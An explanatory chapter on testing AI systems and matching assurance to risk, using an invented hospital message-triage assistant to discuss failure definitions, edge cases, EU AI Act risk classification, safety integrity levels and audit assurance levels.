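# Testing AI systems with edge cases and sensitivity analysis, and matching assurance to risk

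## The system, its intended use and the claim to be tested

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen inputs, judging its outputs, and deciding how far people can rely on it. Developers do this before they release a system, and careful buyers do it again before they use it. Some testers collect difficult cases and check how well the system handles them. Others attack it on purpose, or change its inputs a little at a time and measure how much its outputs change. They all want to know whether the system is fit for purpose, meaning that it does its intended task well and safely enough in the conditions where people will use it.

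Much of the method for testing AI comes from ordinary software engineering. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, apply their general software-testing standards to AI in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025). *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also treats AI testing as part of software testing. As with other software, a score such as "98% correct" can't be interpreted until someone has defined the system, its intended use, and what counts as a failure.

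This section uses two invented systems as examples. The first is an AI assistant that sorts the 200,000 messages a hospital receives from patients each year into urgent, same-day and routine. Of those messages, 2,000 (1%) are truly urgent. The failure that matters is marking an urgent message as routine, because the patient gets worse while the message waits. The second system is a tool that summarises a company's internal meetings. Its summaries can also be wrong, but a bad one usually means a few lost minutes and a correction.

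### The model and the system around it

The hospital's assistant combines a language model with written instructions that define the three categories, software that passes in the message and may filter the result, and staff who open each queue. For a service of this kind, Zhao (2026) says in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the tested configuration includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions, the settings that govern how it picks words, the documents it retrieves, its filters, and the routing of requests. A change to any of these can make earlier results less relevant. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model, which turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use.

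According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations largely test the model on isolated prompts and responses, and leave out the interface and the setting.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two published test sets to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the programming interface that developers use and through the public chat page, with web search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, the programming interface scored 88.5% without search and 80.6% with it. The chat page scored 85.9% and 84.4%. The programming interface therefore scored higher than the chat page without search, but lower with it. The gaps between the two interfaces are small and come from one company's product, but a buyer who read only the 88.5% would have had the wrong figure for three of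 the four set-ups.

The system also includes people. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes up the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety emerges from a whole system and never from a single component. In the hospital, for example, the model may miss an urgent message without causing harm because a nurse skims the routine queue every hour. A patient could also be harmed even though the model sorted their message correctly, if nobody opens the urgent queue that night.

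### The use and the failure

A system's intended use is the task, users, setting and limits that its provider states for it. Intended use matters because the same system can be dependable for one group of users and poor for another. Zhao cites a study in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. The model is therefore a good tool for users whose work resembles the first set but a bad one for those whose work resembles the second.

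The hospital needs to define failure carefully. An assistant that marks all 200,000 messages urgent is useless, but it has a perfect record if the hospital counts only urgent messages marked routine. If the hospital instead measures how often the assistant correctly judges whether a message is urgent, one that never marks anything urgent is right 99% of the time. The hospital also needs to specify the denominator. Twenty missed urgent messages a year are 1% of urgent messages and 0.01% of all messages, and a supplier could honestly report either number. Marking an urgent message same-day is a lesser error, which the hospital may want to count separately.

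Zhao uses an imaginary customer-support service to show what a complete claim should contain. The operator accepts a given version only if, with 95% confidence, the probability of a failure above a stated severity in handling one billing dispute is below 2.5%. The claim also specifies which customers it covers, how long it holds, and how much the service may change before it lapses. A hospital could similarly claim, with 95% confidence, that a given version marks as routine fewer than 1% of the truly urgent messages its patients actually send.

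Where to set the threshold is a judgement about harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to justify the evidence they require by how severe the errors are, who bears them, and whether they can be reversed. It also recommends setting that standard before testing where feasible. Assessors who have already seen the scores are strongly tempted to judge them good enough.

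### Verification and validation

The Singapore Consensus distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use.

A system can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the hospital's specification lists forty symptoms that make a message urgent, and the supplier has verified that the assistant catches all forty in every test. If the list leaves out fever in a patient on chemotherapy, which can be an emergency, the assistant may mark that message routine and still meet its specification.

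In its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation concerned, while verification does not require that insight into the user. A supplier can therefore verify its assistant in-house, but it cannot validate it for a hospital without knowing how that hospital works. Validation needs knowledge from both developers and users. NIST notes that developers know the model well but seldom know how customers will use it, while users know the setting but lack the technical insight.

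"Testing" and "evaluation" don't yet have agreed definitions. NIST uses evaluation as the broad term and treats testing as one method of doing it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK cross-government framework, uses testing for the whole system and evaluation for the model inside it. NIST was still inviting comments on how to define these words in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Readers therefore need to know which sense a writer means by saying that a product "passed evaluation".

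### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

Conventional programs come closer to having a complete specification. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts checking a number with checking an answer in words. A machine can confirm that a measured temperature is below 24 degrees by comparing two numbers. Confirming that "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France requires interpreting the words and knowing something about the world. Deciding whether an answer is fair or appropriate requires judgement, and evaluators may differ. The same is true of "urgent", since two experienced nurses can read the same message and disagree. The grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output passed, is therefore another source of error. Zhao recommends keeping separate version records for the grader and its scoring rules, because a change in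 either can shift the measured reliability of a service that has not changed.

Outputs also vary from run to run. Encarnación and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question three times under identical conditions. The share of questions that drew inconsistent answers ranged from about 6% in the most consistent condition to 21% in the least consistent. Sorting a message correctly once is therefore weak evidence that the system will put the next patient who writes the same words in the same queue.

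The most fundamental difference from ordinary software is that the system's behaviour comes from training data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) points out that traditional validation assumes engineers can trace each output to code that somebody wrote. A trained network has no line of code where a reviewer could look up the rule for chest pain. Testers of ordinary code can also count which statements and branches their tests have exercised. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that AI has no meaningful equivalent, because tests can activate a network's neurons without covering the situations that matter for safety. NIST considers formal verification, a proof that a program meets its specification, out of reach for most large models.

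In Zhao's view, the concepts of software reliability still apply to AI systems, but the modelling gets much harder. That seems right. Conventional software projects also have vague requirements and unpleasant surprises, but people can read the code to check what the tests don't cover. Without readable code, assurance has to rely more on test results.

### Five working terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented hospital |
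|---|---|---|
| Edge case | An input that is rare or lies at the limit of the intended use, and on which failure is more likely or more costly | A request for a repeat prescription that mentions chest pain in its last line |
| Adversarial test | A test in which someone, or a program, searches for inputs that make the system fail | A tester rewords a message about a stroke until the assistant marks it routine |
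| Sensitivity analysis | Measuring how much a system's output varies when its inputs or settings vary, and which of them cause the variation | Testers add spelling mistakes to 500 messages and count how many change category |
| Operational profile | The kinds of input a system meets in use and how often each occurs | One message in a hundred is urgent; the rest are same-day or routine |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true | Trial records give the medical director good reason to believe that the assistant misses under 1% of urgent messages |

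An adversarial test also needs a threat model, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mentions. A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what that attacker can do. The attacker might be a patient who exaggerates to get a quicker reply or a criminal with access to the hospital's software, and showing that the system resists one is little evidence that it resists the other.

Many writers also use "assurance" for the work that produces the confidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, and distinguish assurance from an audit. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, while assurance also examines how people built and deployed the system, and continues throughout the system's life.

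A test sample that follows the operational profile usually contains few edge cases or attacks. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) explains that performance evaluation usually concerns the average case, for which a representative sample is enough, whereas safety evaluation means looking for misbehaviour everywhere, including in places that are hard to predict. Of 1,000 messages drawn at random from the hospital's year, about ten would be urgent, so a sample that represents the work fairly would barely test for the failure that matters.

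### Four claims of rising strength

"We saw no failure" is a very weak claim, because it is true even of a system that nobody has tried. For it to mean anything, the tester also has to report which inputs they ran, how many times they ran them, and who or what graded the outputs. Even then, the claim covers only how the system behaved in past tests.

The claim "The system passed this suite" is firmer because other people can check it. The evidence is a fixed set of test inputs, a pass mark chosen beforehand, a named version of the system and enough repeated runs to allow for varying outputs. The claim covers only those inputs, though readers often apply it more widely. According to Future Ethics' summary of a 2026 NIST statistical report, even evaluators conflate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general.

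"The system will rarely fail in use" is a prediction, and it calls for a different sort of test. Zhao separates testing to find faults, where the tester favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide on acceptance, where the tester imitates real use. For a simple system that gives the same output each time, the quantity at stake is

failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the share of use that input x makes up, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. When outputs vary between runs, F(x) becomes the probability of failing on x. Suppose 1,900 of the hospital's urgent messages are plainly worded and 100 are oblique, and the assistant misses 1% of the plain ones and 20% of the oblique ones. It then misses 19 + 20 = 39 messages a year, about 2% of the 2,000. Move the same assistant to a hospital where half of the 2,000 urgent messages are oblique, and it misses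 10 + 200 = 210, more than 10%. Nothing in the software has changed.

The formula also shows why a count of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average about once in 5,000 years. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A team can therefore fix many edge cases and barely change what patients experience. Testers can still use difficult cases to help predict the failure rate if they correct for how rarely those cases occur in use. Either way, the claim needs a known operational profile, a trustworthy grader, and enough test cases to put a confidence bound on the failure rate.

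Sampling cannot establish the claim that "the system cannot fail". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he allowed exceptions where the possible inputs are finite and a tester can try them all. A tester cannot try every message a patient might write, so the claim would require a proof, and nobody can generally supply one for a large model. Engineers can sometimes supply one for a small part of the system. If a few lines of ordinary code send every message containing the exact words "chest pain" to the urgent queue, whatever the model's output, a reviewer can establish that no such message will end up as routine. That guarantee does not cover a patient who writes of "a weight on my chest".

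Passing the test suite is probably enough for the meeting tool. The hospital's assistant is in a higher risk class because of the harm a missed emergency could do, so the hospital needs evidence for the prediction about how the assistant will behave in use before using it on a real queue.

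## Classifying a system by the harm its failure could do

The hospital and the company with the meeting tool both have to decide how much testing to pay for before they know how often their systems fail. Organisations usually start by putting each system in a risk class based on the harm its failure could do. Under the *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, UK government teams classify a system at the outset by its impact on legal rights and safety, the scale of its use and the novelty of the technology, and use the result to guide how deeply they test. A tool that corrects typing errors can get lighter checks than one that diagnoses illness.

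### From a list of failures to a class

The procedure starts with a list of the ways the system can fail. People who know the setting should help to write it, because a developer may not think of the chemotherapy patient with a fever. For each failure, the assessors judge:

- how severe the harm could be
- how many people the failure could reach
- whether anyone could reverse the harm
- whether someone would notice the failure in time to prevent the harm

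EU lawmakers chose similar factors. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act governs additions to its list of high-risk uses, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how easily the outcome could be corrected, and whether a human can override the system. It must also consider whether people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a vulnerable position. Under Article 7, harm to health never counts as easily reversible. The hospital's patients are vulnerable on most of these counts, since they are often ill and have no say in how the hospital sorts its messages.

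The invented hospital uses three classes. In class 1, a failure can at worst waste time or money, and the loss can be made up. In class 2, a failure could seriously harm a person, but somebody would probably catch it in time. In class 3, a failure could kill or permanently injure someone, or deprive them of a legal right or their livelihood, and nobody is in a position to catch it reliably. The number of people affected matters most when the harm to each is small. One preventable death is enough for class 3, but an overcharge of two euros becomes serious only when it affects a great many customers.

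A system's class depends on its worst credible failure, even if its other failures are mild. Suppose the assistant makes 5,000 sorting errors a year. In 4,980 of them, it ranks a message slightly too high or too low, and a member of staff loses a minute or a patient waits an extra afternoon for a prescription. In the other 20, it marks an urgent message as routine. The average error is trivial, so an assessor who classified by the average would put the assistant in the same class as the meeting tool and test it just as lightly.

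A failure is credible if the assessors can describe an ordinary sequence of events that leads to it. For example, on a Friday evening the assistant might mistake "a weight on my chest" for muscle pain, so the message waits until Monday. Without this restriction, assessors could put any system in class 3, since even a meeting summary could in principle leave out a remark that would have prevented a fire.

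| System and failure | Severity | People it could reach | Reversible? | Noticed in time? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sorter, with a nurse reading the routine queue: urgent message marked routine | Death or lasting injury | 2,000 urgent messages a year | No | Usually, within the hour | 2 |
| Message sorter, without the nurse: urgent message marked routine | Death or lasting injury | 2,000 urgent messages a year | No | Often not | 3 |
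| Message sorter: routine message marked urgent | A minute of staff time | Most patients who write | Yes | Yes, when staff open it | 1 |
| Meeting summariser: decision recorded wrongly | Some repeated work | People who rely on the summary | Yes | Usually, by someone who attended | 1 |

Suppose that about 400 of the hospital's roughly 550 daily messages are routine, and that the nurse spends half a minute reading each of those. This takes more than three hours a day, which a manager looking for savings will notice. If the hospital removes the nurse, a missed emergency waits until someone answers the routine queue, perhaps two days later, and the assistant moves from class 2 to class 3 even though its software hasn't changed.

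The hospital can also lose this protection while it still employs the nurse. A nurse who has learned to trust the "routine" label may skim, and there may be no one to cover the queue when the nurse is sick. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the nurse catches missed emergencies before it puts the assistant in class 2. Even then, the nurse's review doesn't bring the assistant down to class 1, because an hour's delay could harm some patients.

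### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act writes risk classification into law. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and permits high-risk systems subject to strict duties. Most AI systems fall into the two lower levels, limited risk and minimal or no risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts these explicit tiers and binding duties with the voluntary guidance that the United States has so far preferred.

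A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Point 5(d) of the annex includes systems that classify emergency calls and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

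The hospital's assistant probably belongs under point 5(d) because its main task is to pick out emergency messages, though its supplier could argue that a hospital inbox isn't an emergency service and that 99% of the messages in it aren't emergencies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, classify two similar systems as high-risk. One is software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, and the other is a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. The guidelines do not classify software that schedules medical appointments as high-risk. If the assistant is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk by the product route.

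Removing the nurse changes the hospital's own classification but not the legal one. The European Commission holds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and so cannot by itself take the system off the list. In one of its examples, which resembles the hospital's arrangement, an AI system listens to queued emergency calls and flags those that sound life-threatening, while a human call-taker decides which to prioritise. The Commission still considers the system high-risk. This makes sense for a law aimed at suppliers, because a supplier cannot know whether every hospital that buys its product will keep a nurse on the queue. The hospital knows whether it has a nurse there, so it can take that into account in its own classification.

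A listed system can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

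A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or performance at work, can never use the exemption. The Commission's draft counts sorting school applications by the year group applied for as a narrow procedural task, but not scoring or ranking them. An assistant that ranks messages by urgency would therefore be unlikely to qualify.

The legal category is a poor substitute for the hospital's own assessment, because it depends mainly on the task a system performs. The Commission's draft excludes from point 5(d) a tool that transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords, because the tool does not evaluate the call. Yet if it transcribes "she's not breathing" as "she's breathing", the patient could die, so assessors who worked from the worst credible failure might well put it in class 3. One advantage of a fixed list is that a supplier and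 a regulator can usually agree on whether a system schedules appointments or triages patients. They would find it much harder to agree on how bad its worst credible failure is.

### What the Act requires, and from when

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market or into service, to show that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. The hospital's claim about missed urgent messages already has this form. A provider that runs the tests and then picks a threshold its system has already met would not comply.

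According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used. The system should also cope with errors, faults, and attacks such as tampering with its training data. A hospital could therefore expect its supplier to state the system's accuracy, but it would still have to check which messages and errors the figure covers.

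Neither article sets a numerical threshold, such as whether a hospital's system may miss 1% of urgent messages or only 0.1%. The drafters had good reason to leave this open, because a single figure would make little sense for systems as different as exam graders and triage tools. But a provider could then choose a lax threshold in advance and leave a regulator to argue that it was inappropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

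Technical standards are meant to supply much of the missing detail, and a provider that follows an officially published one is legally presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

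The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also blames the slow appointment of national authorities. It changed the dates as follows:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
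| Regulated products (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The supplier of the hospital's assistant therefore has until December 2027 if the assistant is high-risk only as a listed use, and until August 2028 if it is high-risk as a medical device. The regulation also affected how Articles 9 and 15 apply, without amending their wording. For regulated products, the Commission can now limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The regulation also clarifies a grace period, under which a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date can go on selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. So a buyer in 2029 could be offered a triage tool that has never had to meet Article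 9.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment bought time without solving what she considers the real problem, the overregulation of high-risk systems. The postponement is easier to defend if the problem is missing standards, because without it providers could spend heavily on tests that the standards later make obsolete. But it gives hospitals no reason to wait, since a missed emergency does the same harm in 2026 as in 2028.

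### How classification goes wrong

Suppliers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt under Article 6(3), and an exemption frees both them and their customers from their respective high-risk duties. Even an honest supplier may persuade itself that its product only "prepares" for a decision. As the European Commission explains, the Act requires the supplier to record its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database that buyers can search. Authorities can demand the record, reclassify the system, and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A supplier also cannot escape the duties by splitting a triage tool into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses them together if their joint output influences the decision.

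There is also a practical case for self-classification, because developers know their systems best and regulators couldn't examine every AI product before its release. But most of the checks work only if somebody examines the classification, which might not happen until patients have been using the system for months. The hospital should classify the assistant itself and ask the supplier to explain any difference. Even an honest classification by the supplier may be wrong for this hospital, because it was based on a different ward, a different queue or a nurse who has since left.

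General-purpose systems pose a different problem because the same chatbot can plan a holiday or advise on chest pain. If assessors classify these systems by their worst possible use, all of them go in the top class, but going by the most common use misses the dangerous ones. The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system. If the provider markets it for use almost anywhere and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows doctors using the product.

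This approach gives providers a reason to write broad exclusions, which may do little to change how people use the system. The better defence of classification is that assessors can usually classify the finished system in a particular setting. The hospital's assistant has one use, even though the language model inside it has thousands of possible uses. Anyone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can become its legal provider and so take on the duty to test it. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then provide documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a model with such an exclusion could take on all of the testing duties without that help.

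A system's class can also become too low without any change to the software. Suppose a manager at the company with the meeting tool starts using the summaries to see which employees contribute least, and then uses the results in annual reviews. Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A summary that credits an idea to the wrong person used to be a nuisance, but now it could contribute to someone losing their job. Critics can fairly say that a class assigned at purchase then gives false comfort, but the written intended use lets someone see that the company has gone beyond it. If the record says "summaries for people who attended the meeting", using them in staff reviews is plainly a new use that needs a new classification, though the manager may never think to tell anyone.

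The last common error is to guess how likely a failure is and treat the guess as data. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody has measured that probability for a new system. One assessor might guess that the assistant will miss one urgent message in 1,000, or two a year, while another guesses one in 50, or 40 a year. If the hospital accepts the lower guess, gives the assistant a low class and tests it lightly, it may never collect enough evidence to discover that the guess was wrong.

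The procedure above avoids most of this circularity because assessors decide only whether a failure is credible, then use the tests to estimate its frequency. They will sometimes disagree about what is credible, but that judgement is much coarser than choosing between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 50, and it is usually good enough to separate a triage tool from a meeting tool. Where they can't agree, the novelty of the system is a reason to choose the higher class until they have some test results.

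Choosing the higher class can also harm patients. If thorough testing is so expensive that the hospital abandons the assistant, all 200,000 messages stay in a single queue, and a patient with chest pain waits behind requests for repeat prescriptions. Article 7 addresses this by requiring the Commission to consider a system's benefits as well as its harms when it revises the list of high-risk uses. The hospital should also consider both when it decides whether to use the assistant, but it should leave the benefits out of the risk class. Testers need to know how much harm a failure could do, and the system's usefulness doesn't reduce that harm.

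## Matching the depth of testing to the risk class

The hospital doesn't yet know how many missed emergencies its nurse would catch, so it keeps its assistant in class 3. The company has put its meeting tool in class 1. Each now has to turn its class into a test plan. Standards bodies, governments and auditors usually do this with named levels.

Many of them use the phrase "assurance level", which has two meanings. It can mean how rigorous the evidence must be because a failure would be serious, or how much confidence an auditor may place in a conclusion. A hospital can demand great rigour and still receive a report that deserves little confidence, because the consultant who wrote it had only one week and a demonstration login. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of confidence for audits of AI companies, and notes that an auditor could reach a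 high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Rigour set by the harm

The best-known scale for matching rigour to risk comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when a chemical tank overheats. Engineers work out how much risk the safety function must remove, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range of tolerable failure, measured as the probability of failure per demand for functions that are rarely needed and as dangerous failures per hour for those needed often or continuously.

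| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

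The hospital needs the same kind of limit. Its doctors decide that the assistant may mark at most one in 200 urgent messages as routine, which is 10 a year and half the 1% used as an illustration earlier. This limit is their judgment of the most errors they will accept in exchange for urgent patients no longer waiting behind requests for repeat prescriptions.

The assistant receives an urgent message more than five times a day, so its miss rate of one in 200 doesn't qualify as SIL 2 under the middle column, which is for functions that are hardly ever needed. Ten misses a year is one every 876 hours, and even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If only one missed message in ten did serious harm, the assistant would still fail about 11 times too often for SIL 1. So the hospital couldn't honestly present the assistant as a safety system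 in the engineer's sense, and will need other protection for patients whose messages are missed.

The bands also apply less directly to software than to hardware. Engineers can calculate how often a valve or a circuit will fail from records of how such parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so for software IEC 61508 mostly lists techniques that developers should use at each level, such as particular kinds of design review and testing. It also requires a more independent assessor at higher levels. A separate person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation.

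The car and aircraft industries have their own risk classes. Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether the driver could keep control. Together, these ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driver who can reliably catch the failure lowers the level, as the nurse does in the hospital.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Someone independent of the developer has to confirm 30 of the objectives at level A and two at level D. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in the code can change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. As the first section explained, a neural network has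 no meaningful equivalent, so an AI developer could not meet one of the standard's most demanding requirements.

Canada applies the same idea to government decisions about people. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board of Canada issued in 2019, a federal department that wants to automate a decision fills in a published questionnaire, and the score gives the system one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions whose effects are slight, brief and reversible, while Level IV covers very serious effects that nobody can undo. The duties build up as follows:

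- At Level I, the system may decide without human involvement, and the department needs no outside review.
- At Level II, the department must obtain at least one form of expert review, for example from a university researcher or a specialist contractor.
- At Level III, a human must make the final decision, staff must complete training, and the head of the department must approve the system.
- At Level IV, the department needs at least two forms of expert review and the approval of the Treasury Board itself.

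At every level, departments must check their data for bias, but the directive doesn't set an error rate or a number of test cases for any of them. Higher levels mainly require more reviewers and more senior ones. If a system was badly tested, a reviewer may only be able to report that the tests were bad.

The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives the general rule that the rigour of testing should match a system's possible impact on people, services and the organisation. Systems that could endanger lives need "exhaustive testing", possibly with formal verification or an external audit before release. Teams must still test lower-risk tools for every relevant quality. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), adds that teams can choose from a set of test modules according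 to the system's type, use and risk.

This is sound advice on where to focus effort, but teams still have to work out how much is enough. The hospital can neither try every possible message nor expect a formal proof about a large language model (see the first section). Of the three measures the framework suggests for the riskiest systems, the hospital can buy only the external audit.

### Confidence in the conclusion

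Accountants have long offered two grades of assurance so that buyers of an audit know how far to rely on it. For limited assurance, which is common for half-year accounts, the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is normal for annual accounts, the auditor checks records against independent evidence and states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair, though even this falls short of certainty.

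A consultant hired by the hospital could provide either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the consultant reads the supplier's test records, tries a few hundred messages and reports finding nothing alarming, which is close to the weak claim "we saw no failure". For reasonable assurance, the consultant draws messages from the hospital's records, has nurses label them, reruns the supplier's tests and gives an opinion that the assistant misses fewer than one urgent message in 200.

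Brundage and colleagues extend these grades to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. In the table, black-box access means auditors can send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

| Level | Duration and access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
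| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Private test sets; limited attack testing; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; staff in several departments | Reruns of a sample of the company's tests; extensive attack testing; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
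| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; any member of staff; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access to systems, sites and staff | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

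Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels differ mostly in what the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is the only level at which they design the whole audit on the assumption that the company is trying to cheat.

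Auditors can reach accurate conclusions about the wrong thing, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They may test the company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, or test a set-up that differs from the one customers use. The hospital could easily make the second mistake. Suppose the consultant tests the assistant on the supplier's demonstration site, where a filter sends every message mentioning chest pain to the urgent queue, but the hospital's IT department has turned that filter off. The consultant could measure the demonstration site accurately and still learn little about how the assistant handles messages from the hospital's patients. Preventing this takes little effort compared with the rest of the audit. The consultant records the exact version and settings, and somebody at the hospital confirms that they match the live system.

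The hospital also could not rely on someone else's audit of the company that built the underlying language model. Even a favourable AAL-3 finding would concern that company's conduct and its management of large-scale risks, and the hospital would learn almost nothing from it about how its own system handles fever in a chemotherapy patient.

### What a higher level should buy

A level is worth paying for only if it changes the evidence. A higher one should bring six things:

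- **A tighter failure limit.** The limit should fall as the harm grows.
- **More cases.** Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of cases needed to support it with the same confidence.
- **Wider attack testing.** A colleague with a free afternoon may do for the meeting tool. The hospital needs people who know how patients write and others who know how to manipulate language models.
- **Independent testers.** Independence comes in degrees, from a colleague on another team to an organisation that the supplier neither owns nor pays.
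- **Deeper access.** Testers who can see the assistant's instructions, filters and logs can look for the causes of a failure and work out which other messages it would affect.
- **More frequent repetition.** Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding.

Spending more on one of these can't fully make up for the lack of another. If the supplier picks 10,000 easy messages and grades its own results, the hospital learns less than it would from 1,000 messages chosen by somebody with no stake in the sale.

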